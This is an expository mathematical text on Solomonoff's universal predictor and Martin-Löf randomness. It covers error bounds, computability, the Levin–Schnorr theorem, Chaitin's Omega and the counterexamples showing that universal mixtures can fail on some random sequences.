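If a 100-bit program describes the source, the total expected divergence is at most 69.3 and the total expected squared error is at most about 34.7. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total squared error, so M makes at most about 3,470 such errors on average over the whole infinite sequence. For errors larger than 0.01, the limit is about 347,000. These limits apply to averages, so a single run may exceed them, but the chance of more than 34,700 errors above 0.1 is at most one in ten. Hutter also gives a sharper bound for a related measure of error that compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that the total of this measure exceeds 69.3 by more than 10 is below 1%.

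When the source is a single computable sequence, no averaging is necessary. If a 100-bit program computes the sequence, M's total loss on it is at most 100 bits. M can therefore give the correct bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, because each time adds at least one bit to the loss.

The theorem also limits how many extra mistakes result from predicting with M instead of μ. Suppose one person guesses each bit by choosing whichever value M makes more probable, and another does the same with μ. Hutter shows that the square root of the first person's expected number of mistakes exceeds the square root of the second's by at most √(2K(μ) ln 2), which is about 11.8 when K(μ) is 100 bits. If the person using μ expects 10,000 mistakes, the person using M expects at most about 12,500. Over a longer period in which the person using μ expects a million mistakes, the person using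 M expects at most 2.4% more.

For complicated sources, the bound on total error can be far too high. Hutter's example is a source that repeats one picture whose shortest description takes a million bits. The bound allows roughly a million errors. But once the picture has appeared in the data, M's future error depends on how many more bits are needed to describe the source given the data so far, plus a small term for the length of the data. M makes few further errors because "repeat that picture" is a short description.

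No other choice of weights could improve the bound by much. If a short program can approximate the weights from below, they exceed 2^(−K(μ)) by at most a constant factor. A counting argument also shows that any predictor must make a number of errors proportional to K(μ) on most sources.

### A sequence of zeros

Solomonoff's theorem limits the total error without fixing when the errors occur. They can be very unevenly spread, even on the sequence 000…. After n zeros, M gives a 1 the probability

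$$M(1\mid 0^n)\approx 2^{-K(n)},$$

where 0ⁿ is a string of n zeros and the two sides agree up to a constant factor. It cannot be much smaller, because a program for n, with a fixed number of extra bits, can print n zeros followed by a 1. Nor can it be much larger. At most one of the strings 1, 01, 001 and so on can begin the sequence, so M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1. A program can approximate these probabilities from below, and no such list of probabilities can exceed 2^(−K(n)) by more than a constant factor. Dividing by M's probability for 0ⁿ changes little, since a short program prints zeros forever and keeps that probability above a fixed positive number.

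The number K(n) does not grow smoothly. Most numbers near a million have no description shorter than about 20 bits, so the probability M assigns to a 1 there is typically about one in a million or less. But 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 can be described by the number 20 and an instruction to raise 2 to that power. Leaving aside the constant, about 9 bits suffice, so M's probability of a 1 jumps to at least about one in 400. The contrast grows with n. A typical number near 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes at least about 1,000 bits to describe, whereas 2¹⁰⁰⁰ itself takes about 17 plus the constant.

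The jumps shrink toward zero, but no program can compute, for any given size, a point after which they stay below it. Suppose a program could compute, for each k, a number N(k) such that K(n) exceeds k for all n ≥ N(k). The program and k would then be enough to describe N(k), and for large k this description takes far fewer than k bits. So K(N(k)) would be less than k, which contradicts the assumption. M's user therefore knows that the probability of a 1 will eventually stay below one in a billion, but cannot calculate a point by which this will have happened.

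Hutter admits that these jumps look odd, but partly defends them. Simple dates are sometimes special. For example, programmers expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo follows the powers of two. He concedes that nothing unusual happens on most simple dates, but the jumps have a finite total, so they cannot be large too often. A forecaster who does not know when the sequence began would also have to average over possible starting points, which smooths out the jumps.

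On most of the sequence, M does at least as well as Laplace's rule, which assigns probability 1/(n + 2) to a 1 after n zeros, and over long stretches M does much better. Laplace's rule loses about 20 bits over the first million zeros, and its total loss grows without limit. It then assigns a probability of only about one half to the next million bits all being 0, and zero probability to all remaining bits being 0. Philosophers of science have long regarded this as a defect, because under the rule no number of black ravens could confirm that all ravens are black. M's probability that all remaining bits are 0, by contrast, approaches 1.

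### The cost in computability

A program can approximate M's probabilities for strings from below, but M's predictions are only limit computable. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate the predictions from below, and Sterkenburg found a much shorter proof.

No program can approach M's predictions from below. If one could, it could build a sequence by adding 1s until it finds that M's probability of another 1 exceeds one half, adding a 0 there, and repeating. The search always succeeds, because any finite string followed by 1s forever is a computable sequence, and on it M's probability of a 1 approaches 1. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s, and at each 0, M's probability for the correct bit is below one half. This contradicts the fact that M's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 on every computable sequence.

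The argument relies on estimates from below because once such an estimate passes one half, it can never fall back. Estimates from above work just as well if the program waits until the estimate of M's probability of a 0 falls below one half. The argument does not apply to M's actual predictions because their estimates can move in either direction, so a program might add a 0 based on an estimate that later falls below one half.

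To repair the lost probability, Solomonoff proposed dividing M's probabilities for the two possible next bits by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The rescaled predictor is a measure, and it still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Another approach is to remove from M the contribution of every program whose output stops. Leike and Hutter determined how computable each version is.

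| Version | Probability of a string | Probability of the next bit |
|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable | limit computable |
| M, rescaled at each bit | limit computable | limit computable |
| M without programs that stop writing | not limit computable, for some universal machines | not limit computable, for some universal machines |

### Why not mix the computable measures directly?

Sterkenburg argues that for anyone who accepts an incomputable predictor, the mixture over all computable measures is a more natural choice than M. Solomonoff described this mixture in 1964. It dominates every computable measure, so the convergence proof works without change. It is also a measure rather than only a semimeasure, and it expresses a simpler assumption, that the data come from a computable measure. Using M amounts to assuming that the data come from a monotone machine with random input, which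 may stop producing data at any point.

M's main advantage is that programs can approximate it. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it. M is limit computable, but a mixture that leaves out the programs that stop may not be, as the last row of the table shows, because excluding them requires establishing that a program will write forever. Leike and Hutter proved this only for weights that come from program lengths on certain machines, so their result does not rule out a more computable mixture with other weights.

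Hutter gives a related reason for choosing M's hypotheses, the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Of the classes of measures and semimeasures he compared, this is the largest with a limit computable semimeasure that dominates every member. No limit computable semimeasure dominates all limit computable measures.

Sterkenburg doubts that limit computability makes a predictor usable. To issue a forecast, the user has to stop the approximation. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecasts are computable, and by Putnam's argument they fail on some computable sequence. Otherwise, the user still relies on something that no program can supply. Sterkenburg also rejects the idea that M is the best compromise between universality and computability. One could equally say that it fails at both, because its predictions are not computable and its hypotheses include more sources than anyone wanted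 to cover.

Either M or the direct mixture can be used to prove that some predictor can learn every computable source, but the direct mixture is easier to interpret. M is more useful as a target for approximation, because more computing time never worsens the lower bounds on the probabilities it assigns to strings. However, nobody can calculate how close those bounds are, and estimates of M's predictions may get worse with more computing time.

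### The choice of universal machine

Each universal machine defines a different M, but as with Kolmogorov complexity, the choice of machine matters only up to a constant. If a code of c bits lets machine U simulate machine V, the total log loss of U's predictor on any sequence is at most c bits higher than V's. Solomonoff's theorem holds for each predictor, with K(μ) measured on its own machine. On data from a computable source, both predictors converge to the source's probabilities with probability 1, and hence to each other.

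Early predictions have no such protection. We can modify any universal machine to read one extra bit at the start. If that bit is 0, the modified machine prints a thousand 0s followed by 1s forever, and if it is 1, the machine behaves like the original. The modified machine is also universal, but after a thousand 0s its predictor gives a probability of more than one half to the next bit being 1. If another 0 arrives, the predictor rules out the hypothesis that 1s follow and from then on predicts exactly as the original would. A predictor can recover because it sees the correct bit whatever it forecast, while an agent whose actions affect what it sees may never discover its mistake.

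Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for strings shorter than the code that translates between machines. He proposes putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the data, so that the predictor has a long string from the start and the choice among reasonable machines matters less. But this still requires deciding which machines are reasonable. Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's convergence theorem cannot settle that question, because it applies equally to all universal machines.

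## Martin-Löf randomness as the absence of detectable patterns

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1, which allows exceptions but does not specify which sequences they are. Probability alone cannot identify them, because under a fair coin every infinite sequence has probability 0, including those that nobody would find surprising. In 1966 Martin-Löf used programs to separate the sequences that are typical of a measure from those that are not.

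### Improbable and surprising sequences

In 20 tosses of a fair coin, 20 zeros are as likely as any particular irregular series, with a probability of about one in a million, but only the zeros would make people suspect that the coin is biased. Laplace explained this suspicion by noting that series with an easily grasped rule are far rarer than irregular ones. Intuition is a poor way to tell the two apart, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people see patterns in random data and miss real ones elsewhere.

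No infinite sequence has every property that a sequence of fair coin flips has with probability 1, such as having 1s as half its bits in the long run. Defining a typical sequence as one with all these properties would therefore make no sequence typical, as Antony Eagle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*. For any sequence x, the coin flips differ from x with probability 1, so a typical sequence would have to differ from x, and x can't differ from itself.

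A short list of properties is too weak to define randomness. For example, half the bits in 101010… are 1s, as expected of a random sequence, but the sequence is predictable. In 1909 Émile Borel studied a stricter property, *normality*, which requires all strings of the same length to appear equally often. This excludes 101010…, where 11 never appears. But in 1933 David Champernowne described a normal sequence that anyone can continue by writing the whole numbers in order. In binary, the numbers 0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 give 011011100101…. Each bit can be computed from its position in the sequence, even though the few bits before it don't help predict it.

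### Martin-Löf tests

Martin-Löf adapted significance tests from statistics. A statistician rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair if the data fall into a set with very small probability under that hypothesis. For an infinite sequence, one rejection proves little, because many typical sequences begin with 20 zeros. Martin-Löf therefore required rejection at every level of significance before a sequence counts as nonrandom.

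A *Martin-Löf test* for a computable measure μ is a program that produces a list of finite strings for each positive integer k. The probability under μ that a sequence begins with a string on list k must be at most 2⁻ᵏ. A sequence fails the test if, for every k, it begins with a string on list k. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* with respect to μ if it passes every such test.

One such pattern is "every second bit repeats the one before", as in 11 00 00 11…. Under a fair coin, the two bits of a pair match with probability one half. Let list k contain every string made of k matching pairs. It has 2ᵏ strings, each with probability 2⁻²ᵏ, so its total probability is 2⁻ᵏ, or one in 1,048,576 at k = 20. A sequence in which all pairs match fails the test because it begins with a string from every list. If the first 20 pairs match but the 21st does not, the sequence passes, because it begins with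 a string from each of the first 20 lists but from none of the later ones.

The lists may be infinite, and the program may take any amount of time to add a string. It must therefore eventually detect the pattern if it is present, but it need not confirm that the pattern is absent.

Under a fair coin, every computable sequence fails the test whose list k contains only the sequence's first k bits, a string with probability 2⁻ᵏ. So 000…, 101010… and Champernowne's sequence are not Martin-Löf random.

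### One test that replaces all others

The sequences that fail a given test have total probability at most 2⁻ᵏ for every k, so their total probability is 0. There are only countably many tests, because each is given by a program, so the sequences that fail at least one test also have total probability 0. A fair coin therefore produces a Martin-Löf random sequence with probability 1.

Martin-Löf also proved that there is a *universal test*, meaning that any sequence that passes it passes every other test. Constructing it requires a program that lists every test. No program can list every computable measure, but one can list every test, because a faulty test puts too much probability on one of its lists after finitely many strings. The program can therefore go through all programs that list strings and discard any string that would push the probability of list k above 2⁻ᵏ. For measures whose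 probabilities a program can only approximate, Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2011), in *Randomness with respect to a class of measures*, let the lists exceed this limit by up to a factor of two, which doesn't change the result.

List k of the universal test combines list k + 1 of the first test, list k + 2 of the second, and so on. Its probability is at most 2^(−(k+1)) + 2^(−(k+2)) + … = 2⁻ᵏ, so the universal test is valid. If a sequence fails any individual test, each of that test's lists contains a string that begins the sequence. The same is then true of every list of the universal test, so the sequence fails that test too.

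### The Levin–Schnorr theorem

In 1973 Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently connected these tests with complexity. In the modern form of their theorem, the following conditions are equivalent for any computable measure μ and any infinite sequence x, where x₍₁:ₙ₎ denotes the first n bits of x.

1. *Tests.* The sequence passes every Martin-Löf test for μ.
2. *Compression.* For some constant c and every n, K(x₍₁:ₙ₎) ≥ −log₂ μ(x₍₁:ₙ₎) − c. Under a fair coin, this means that no program for the first n bits is more than c bits shorter than n.
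3. *Betting.* At odds that are fair according to μ, no gambler can win an unlimited amount with a strategy that a program can approximate from below.
4. *Prediction.* The ratio M(x₍₁:ₙ₎)/μ(x₍₁:ₙ₎) stays below some constant.

Betting and prediction agree because a gambler's capital is a ratio of probabilities. Suppose she starts with one unit and always stakes 90% of her capital on a 1 and 10% on a 0, at the odds for a fair coin. Each 1 multiplies her capital by 1.8 and each 0 multiplies it by 0.2, so her capital after any string is the string's probability under a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.9, divided by its probability under the fair coin. In general, a gambler who divides her stakes according to a semimeasure ν, at the odds for μ, has capital ν(x)/μ(x) after the string x. Since M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν, a gambler who stakes according to M always has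 at least a fixed fraction, depending on ν, of the capital of one who stakes according to ν. No gambler who uses such a ν can therefore make unbounded capital on a sequence where the gambler who uses M does not.

The gambler can turn a failed test into a winning strategy. Whenever the test adds a string s to one of its lists, she stakes μ(s) on the sequence beginning with s and collects one unit if it does. List k costs her at most 2⁻ᵏ, so one unit of capital covers all the lists. On a sequence that fails the test, she collects a unit from every list. Conversely, a gambler who starts with one unit and bets at fair odds has a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ of ever reaching 2ᵏ units, since otherwise her average winnings would be positive. The strings on which she has reached 2ᵏ therefore form list k of a Martin-Löf test, and every sequence on which she wins without limit fails it.

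To connect betting with compression, Bienvenu and colleagues describe a game. Alice chooses an infinite sequence and Bob, without seeing it, chooses a finite string. If Bob's string has length n and Alice's sequence begins with it, she pays him 2ⁿ. If Alice tosses a fair coin, Bob's average payment is 1 whatever he chooses. Now let Bob choose each string s with probability 2^(−K(s)). Against a particular sequence x, his average payment is

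$$\sum_{n} 2^{\,n-K(x_{1:n})}.$$

This sum is finite if x is random and infinite if programs can compress the beginnings of x by arbitrarily many bits.

It remains to show that a sequence that fails a test is compressible. The strings on list 2k of the test have a total probability of at most 2⁻²ᵏ, which is small enough for a self-delimiting code to give each string s on the list a code word k bits shorter than s, up to a constant. Since the sequence begins with a string on every such list, some of its beginnings can be compressed by arbitrarily many bits.

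Programs must be self-delimiting here. If something other than the program itself marked its end, the program's length would carry extra information, and every infinite sequence would have highly compressible beginnings. Suppose a sequence begins with w, the m-th string in a list of all strings. The next m bits can then serve as a program that outputs w followed by those same bits, because the program's length, m, identifies w.

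The prediction condition can also be stated in terms of log loss. On every sequence, M's total loss exceeds μ's by at most a constant. μ's total loss exceeds M's by at most a constant exactly when the sequence is random with respect to μ. *Predictability and Randomness* (Schubert, 1977) expresses this in terms of optimality, proving that a sequence is random for a computable measure exactly when that measure is an optimal predictor of it. Levin had announced many of the theorems in 1970, but Schubert learned of this only in the final months of his work. A bounded difference in total loss does not settle whether M's individual predictions converge to μ's.

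### Paying for the description

The compression condition also yields a measure of surprise for finite strings. The *randomness deficiency* of a string x with respect to μ is

$$d(x)=-\log_2\mu(x)-K(x),$$

which for a fair coin is simply the length of the string minus its complexity.

A string of 1,000 zeros has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under a fair coin, as does every other string of that length. A program can print the zeros using only the number 1,000 and a short instruction. If the shortest such program is 30 bits long, the string's randomness deficiency, its length minus the length of that program, is 970 bits. For a typical string of 1,000 tosses, the shortest program is about as long as the string, so the deficiency is near zero or negative.

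Large deficiencies are rare. If a string x has a deficiency of at least k bits, then μ(x) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ × 2^(−K(x)). The numbers 2^(−K(x)) add up to at most 1, so the probability of getting such a string is at most 2⁻ᵏ, or 2⁻⁹⁷⁰ for a deficiency of at least 970 bits.

This explains what is wrong with choosing a pattern after seeing the data. If a pattern has probability 2⁻ᵐ and its description takes ℓ bits, it counts for only m − ℓ bits of evidence against randomness. Any particular string of 1,000 fair coin tosses has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but specifying an ordinary one takes about 1,000 bits, so pointing it out afterwards provides almost no evidence. By the same sum as before, the probability that some pattern that counts for k bits or more will occur is at most 2⁻ᵏ, however many patterns people look for.

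Suppose an observer notices a run of twenty 1s starting at toss 437. The chance of a run at that place is one in a million, or 20 bits. Naming one place among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which leaves at most 10, or one chance in a thousand. This fits the direct calculation, which gives a probability of about one in 2,000 for such a run anywhere in 1,000 tosses. Statisticians make a similar correction when they test many hypotheses on the same data.

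The philosopher David Lewis used "quasi-miracle" for an outcome that is remarkable as well as improbable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Chance versus Randomness*, Eagle suggests that complexity gives a good account of the difference between remarkable outcomes and merely improbable ones.

### Definable patterns that no program can detect

It is tempting to describe a Martin-Löf random sequence as one with no surprising pattern that anybody could specify in finitely many words. This is too strong, and a number that Chaitin defined is the standard counterexample. Feed a universal machine with fair coin tosses as its self-delimiting program. The probability that it halts is

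$$\Omega=\sum_{p\ \text{halts}}2^{-|p|}.$$

This finite definition determines every binary digit of Ω, yet the sequence of digits is Martin-Löf random with respect to the fair coin.

To prove it, suppose someone has the first n digits of Ω. She runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p halts, until the total reaches the number given by those n digits. The programs that have not yet halted can together add less than 2⁻ⁿ. Any program of n bits or fewer would add at least 2⁻ⁿ, so if it has not halted by now, it never will. She therefore knows every program of up to n bits that halts, and can find a string that none of them prints. That string has complexity above n. She computed it from the n digits and a fixed set of instructions, so the digits must have complexity at least n − c for some constant c.

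A natural attempt at a test for Ω would put only the first k digits of Ω in list k, giving the list probability 2⁻ᵏ. This fails because a program can only estimate these digits from the programs that have halted so far. Whenever another program halts and changes the first k digits of the estimate, the test has to add another string to list k, but the first string already used up all the probability the list may have. Using 2k digits leaves room for 2ᵏ guesses, but for all large k this is still too few.

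Martin-Löf randomness is therefore the absence of patterns that a program can detect, and people can define some patterns that no program can detect. *Calibrating Randomness* cites a theorem by Antonín Kučera and Theodore Slaman which implies that Ω, whose value depends on the choice of universal machine, is essentially the only random number that a program can approximate from below.

One could strengthen the definition of randomness to exclude every pattern definable in a fixed mathematical language, such as the language of arithmetic. This would still exclude only countably many patterns, so a fair coin would still produce a random sequence with probability 1. But no random sequence would then be definable in that language.

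### One sequence, two measures

Randomness is always relative to a measure. Suppose a coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9 produces 900 ones in 1,000 tosses. Under that coin's measure, the string has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁶⁹, and it is very unlikely to have a program much shorter than 469 bits, so its deficiency is near zero. Under a fair coin's measure, the string has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Since it has a program of roughly 500 bits, its deficiency is around 500 bits. If the tosses continue forever, then with probability 1 the sequence is random for the 0.9 coin and its deficiency for the fair coin grows without limit.

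The same applies to the matching pairs. If a fair coin determines the first bit of each pair and the second bit is a copy of it, the resulting sequence fails the test for a fair coin but is, with probability 1, random for the measure that describes this procedure. Even Champernowne's sequence is random for the measure that gives it probability 1. No test for that measure can exclude it, because each of its initial segments has probability 1.

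Different measures can also have the same random sequences. If only the first toss of a coin is biased, with a probability of 0.9 for a 1, the probability of any string differs from the fair coin's by at most a factor of five, so the ratio in the prediction condition stays bounded for both measures or for neither. In *Constructive equivalence relations on computable probability measures*, Bienvenu and Merkle treat two measures as equivalent if the same sequences are random for both.

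### Von Mises, Schnorr and stronger notions

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises proposed a definition of random sequences in 1919. His *collectives* are sequences in which the frequency of 1s has a limit that no gambler can change by using earlier bits to choose which later bits to bet on. Von Mises did not specify which selection rules the gambler could use. If every mathematical function counts as a rule, then for any sequence with infinitely many 1s, some rule selects exactly the 1s. Alonzo Church solved this problem in 1940 by allowing only computable rules, arguing that a gambler cannot use a system she is unable to calculate.

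Jean Ville had already found a more serious fault in 1939. For any countable set of selection rules, he constructed a sequence in which the share of 1s tends to one half in every selected subsequence, but never falls below one half in any initial segment of the full sequence. With a fair coin, the lead switches between 1s and 0s infinitely often with probability 1. The chance that the 1s have never been behind is about one in 1,250 after a million tosses. After 4ᵏ tosses it is below 2⁻ᵏ, so the strings of that length in which the 1s have never been behind can serve as list k of a Martin-Löf test, which Ville's sequence fails. Von Mises's gambler can choose only when to bet, but a gambler in the Levin–Schnorr theorem can also vary her stakes, which lets her profit from Ville's sequence.

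Schnorr argued in 1971 that Martin-Löf's tests are too permissive, because the probability of list k must be at most 2⁻ᵏ but may not be computable. He accepted only tests in which the probability of each list is computable. With fewer tests, more sequences count as random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* contains several objections to Schnorr randomness. There is no universal Schnorr test, because for each Schnorr test, some computable sequence passes it. In some Schnorr random sequences, the even-numbered bits determine the odd-numbered ones and vice versa, whereas each half of a Martin-Löf random sequence remains random even for programs that can read the other half. Eagle gives most weight to Yongge Wang's 1996 result that some Schnorr random sequences are not even collectives, so a computable selection rule can exploit them. Schnorr's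 complaint itself also seems weak, since a statistician needs only an upper limit on the probability to reject a hypothesis, and Martin-Löf's tests supply one.

Stronger notions of randomness admit more tests. *2-randomness* is Martin-Löf randomness with programs that can consult an oracle for the halting problem. Such a program can calculate the digits of Ω, so Ω is not 2-random. *Weak 2-randomness*, which lies between Martin-Löf randomness and 2-randomness, uses ordinary programs but only requires the probabilities of the lists to approach zero, with no computable bound needed on how fast they do so.

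| Notion | What excludes a sequence | Champernowne's sequence | Ville's sequence | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Mises–Church | a computable selection rule that changes the frequency | not random | random | random |
| Schnorr | a test whose lists have computable probabilities | not random | not random | random |
| Martin-Löf | a test whose list k has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ | not random | not random | random |
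| Weak 2-randomness | a test whose lists have probabilities that approach zero | not random | not random | not random |
| 2-randomness | a Martin-Löf test with a halting oracle | not random | not random | not random |

The table treats the fair coin as the measure, and takes Ville's sequence to be the one built against all computable selection rules.

### Learners who report patterns

These notions can also be defined through learning. A learner reads a sequence bit by bit and after each bit gives a computable answer, "yes" if she thinks she has found a rare pattern and "no" otherwise. *A Note on the Learning-Theoretic Characterizations of Randomness and Convergence* (Steifer, 2022) describes how different standards of success correspond to different notions of randomness.

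Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein proved that a sequence is weakly 2-random exactly when no such learner answers "yes" infinitely often on it while having probability 0 of doing so under the measure. If she must instead eventually answer only "yes", again with probability 0 under the measure, the result is *weak 1-randomness*, which is weaker than Martin-Löf randomness. Francesca Zaffora Blando found the corresponding standard for Martin-Löf randomness. The learner must answer "yes" infinitely often on the sequence, and for every n her probability of giving more than n such answers must be at most 2⁻ⁿ. Each "yes" then adds about one bit of surprise. For the matching pairs, she can answer "yes" after each pair as long as all pairs so far have matched.

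Ω illustrates the difference. Steifer gives a construction that works for any sequence whose digits are limit computable. Applied to Ω, it gives a learner who compares the data with her current estimate of Ω and answers "yes" whenever they agree on more initial digits than ever before. On Ω this happens infinitely often, because each digit of the estimate eventually settles. On any other sequence it happens only finitely often, because the data and the estimate eventually disagree permanently at some digit. So Ω is not weakly 2-random. But the learner does not meet Zaffora Blando's standard, because the probability of at least n false alarms falls too slowly as n grows.

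Zaffora Blando had also asked what happens if the share of "yes" answers must approach 100%. Steifer proved that this requirement again yields weak 2-randomness. For any learner, a second learner can count the first one's "yes" answers and, while the count is k, repeat a cycle of one "no" and k "yes" answers. The second learner's share of "yes" answers approaches 100% exactly when the first learner answers "yes" infinitely often.

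*Patterns and Probabilities* (Zaffora Blando, 2020) concludes that the algorithmically random sequences are those from which no computable method of this kind can extrapolate any pattern. This supports reading randomness as the absence of detectable patterns, provided that detection is defined.

### Is the level a convention?

Tests, compression and betting all lead to the same Martin-Löf random sequences, which suggests that the notion is not an artifact of one definition. Its defenders give this as a reason to single it out from the infinitely many notions of randomness that Steifer counts. But 2-randomness is equally robust, because the proofs of the Levin–Schnorr theorem and the universal test still work if every program may consult a halting oracle.

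Martin-Löf's notion suits the study of M in particular because the gamblers it allows are exactly those who bet according to the semimeasures that M mixes. A sequence is therefore random for μ exactly when M's advantage over μ stays bounded. For a predictor with a different class of hypotheses, there would be reason to choose a different notion of randomness.

Another objection is that no finite amount of data can establish whether a sequence is random. A thousand zeros followed by endless fair coin tosses is Martin-Löf random with probability 1, because the zeros raise any gambler's capital only by a finite factor. A thousand irregular bits followed by endless zeros is computable, so it is not random for a fair coin. Terwijn therefore distinguishes a theory of randomness for finite objects from one for infinite objects, though the two have many connections.

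Randomness deficiency connects the randomness of infinite sequences with that of finite strings. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that the deficiency of an infinite sequence is, up to a constant, the largest deficiency among its beginnings, and that the sequence is random exactly when its deficiency is finite. They also propose judging a finite string by the smallest deficiency of any infinite sequence that begins with it. A sequence that begins with 1,000 zeros may be random, but its deficiency for a fair coin is at least about 970 bits.

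A program can approximate K from above, so it can approximate the deficiency from below. It may eventually find a pattern, but it can never rule out that a longer search would reveal one. Like K, the deficiency also depends on the universal machine, so a deficiency of only 5 bits might disappear in another programming language.

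## Whether the universal predictor succeeds on every random sequence

When M is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, its predictions can fail on a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the source. Solomonoff's theorem permits this because it allows M to fail on a set of sequences with probability 0. The sequences that are not random for the source also form a set of probability 0, and Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity stated as a theorem that M fails only on these. Hutter (2003) then asked whether the theorem was true in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*.

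### Where the expected proof breaks

On a sequence that is random for μ, the ratio

$$R_n=\frac{M(x_{1:n})}{\mu(x_{1:n})}$$

stays between two positive numbers. The lower one comes from dominance and the upper one from the Levin–Schnorr theorem. M's probability for the nth bit that occurs, divided by μ's, is Rₙ/Rₙ₋₁. If R approached a limit, this quotient would approach 1, and M's predictions for the bits that occur would converge to μ's.

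But a bounded ratio need not approach a limit. If R alternated between 1/2 and 1 forever, M would assign the correct bit twice the probability that μ does at one step and half at the next. M's predictions would never converge to μ's, even though their total losses would never differ by more than 1 bit.

If a computable measure ν took M's place, a gambler could profit from such swings. She would bet according to ν whenever the ratio of ν to μ fell to 1/2, and stop when it rose to 1. Each swing would double her capital, so the sequence would not be random. This strategy requires her to recognise when the ratio is low. A program that approximates M from below can confirm that the ratio of M to μ is high, but never that it is low, because the estimate may still rise.

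*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2006) describes earlier attempts to prove that M succeeds on every random sequence. A 1987 theorem by Vladimir Vovk was slightly too weak, and the textbook's proof contained an error. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) explains that nobody can repair that proof, because the claim is false for some versions of M.

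Before the question was answered, Hutter showed that no proof relying on dominance alone could settle it. Suppose a mixture gives equal weight to two coins that land 1 with probability 0.25 and 0.75, and the data are 101010…. After every even number of bits, both coins have given the data the same probability, so the mixture predicts 0.5 and never converges to either coin. The mixture's probability for the data is never more than twice either coin's, so the sequence is still random for both coins under the mixture's version of the prediction condition. Adding a fair coin to the mixture would remove this example, because the probability the fair coin gives the data, relative to either of the other two, grows without limit. Hutter found that convergence holds for classes of coins whose biases are dense and fails for classes with gaps. M's list has no gap this simple, so a counterexample for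 M has to use a hypothesis that programs can only approximate.

### A random sequence on which M fails

Hutter and Muchnik build their counterexample in three steps. They first use M to define a sequence α that is random for a fair coin. To extend a string s of length n − 1, they add a 0 if M(s0) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, and otherwise a 1. This keeps M's probability for the first n bits at or below 2⁻ⁿ. If M(s) ≤ 2^(−(n−1)) and M(s0) > 2⁻ⁿ, then M(s1) < 2⁻ⁿ, because M(s0) + M(s1) ≤ M(s). The fair coin's probability for the first n bits is exactly 2⁻ⁿ, so R never exceeds 1 and α is random.

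A program can approximate α from below. It applies the same rule to its current estimates of M, and as these rise, some 0s change to 1s. If we read α as a binary number between 0 and 1, each change makes the approximation of α larger. By the theorem of Kučera and Slaman, α is therefore a halting probability like Ω.

Next, they define a semimeasure ν that spreads probability evenly over all sequences smaller than α when read as binary numbers, and gives none to the rest. Because the estimates of α only rise, a program can approximate ν from below. After each beginning of α, ν's prediction depends on where α lies in the interval of numbers that share this beginning. If α lies in the left half, the next bit is 0 and ν gives it probability 1, since everything in the right half is larger than α. If α lies in the right half, the next bit is 1, but ν gives it a probability below one half. The table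 shows this for the first bits of an α of about 0.70.

| Bits so far | Position of α in the interval | Next bit | ν's probability for that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 101 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1011 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

The second column is also the ratio of ν's probability to the fair coin's, and it never settles.

The last step mixes ν into M:

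$$M'(x)=\tfrac89\,\nu(x)+\tfrac19\,M(x).$$

M′ is still universal, because it gives every string at least a ninth of M's probability, so its total loss is never more than 3.2 bits above M's. Whenever a prefix s of α is followed by 01, M(s) ≤ 4ν(s) and ν gives the 0 probability 1. M′ therefore gives the 0 a probability of at least 8/(8 + 4) = 2/3, while the fair coin gives it 1/2. In a random sequence, 01 starts at a quarter of all positions on average, so M′ never stops making this error, at a rate of about once every four bits.

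This construction gives ν a large weight, but Hutter and Muchnik also give an indirect proof that needs only an arbitrarily small weight. They define a second semimeasure whose ratio to the fair coin jumps between 1/2 and 1 along α. If M's ratio converges along α, then adding any amount of this semimeasure to M gives a universal predictor whose ratio does not converge. So either M or the slightly altered version fails on α, though the proof does not establish which.

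Hutter and Muchnik prove that every universal M also succeeds on some nonrandom sequences. Laplace's rule gives a simple example. Laplace's measure assigns n zeros a probability of 1/(n + 1), while M's probability for them stays above a fixed positive number, so the sequence 000… is not random for that measure. Yet both predictors' probabilities for the next 0 approach 1.

### Every universal mixture fails

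Hutter and Muchnik's theorem leaves open whether some universal machines give a predictor that succeeds on every random sequence, which would have been a reason to prefer those machines. In *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) proved that every *universal mixture* fails on some sequence that is random for the fair coin. A universal mixture is a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with weights that a program can approximate from below.

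A universal mixture already contains the misleading semimeasure with a positive weight, so there is no need to add it. Lattimore and Hutter use the same α, built from the mixture M. For an easier version of the theorem, they define a semimeasure that equals M on strings whose every 1 appears where the rule for α permits it, and is 0 on all other strings. It agrees with M all along α, so its share of the mixture never shrinks. But wherever α continues with a 0, it gives the bit 1 probability 0 without giving the bit 0 any more than M does. At every 0 in α, M therefore assigns at least a fixed amount of probability to the data ending, and its probabilities for the two possible bits add up to too little for both to approach 1/2.

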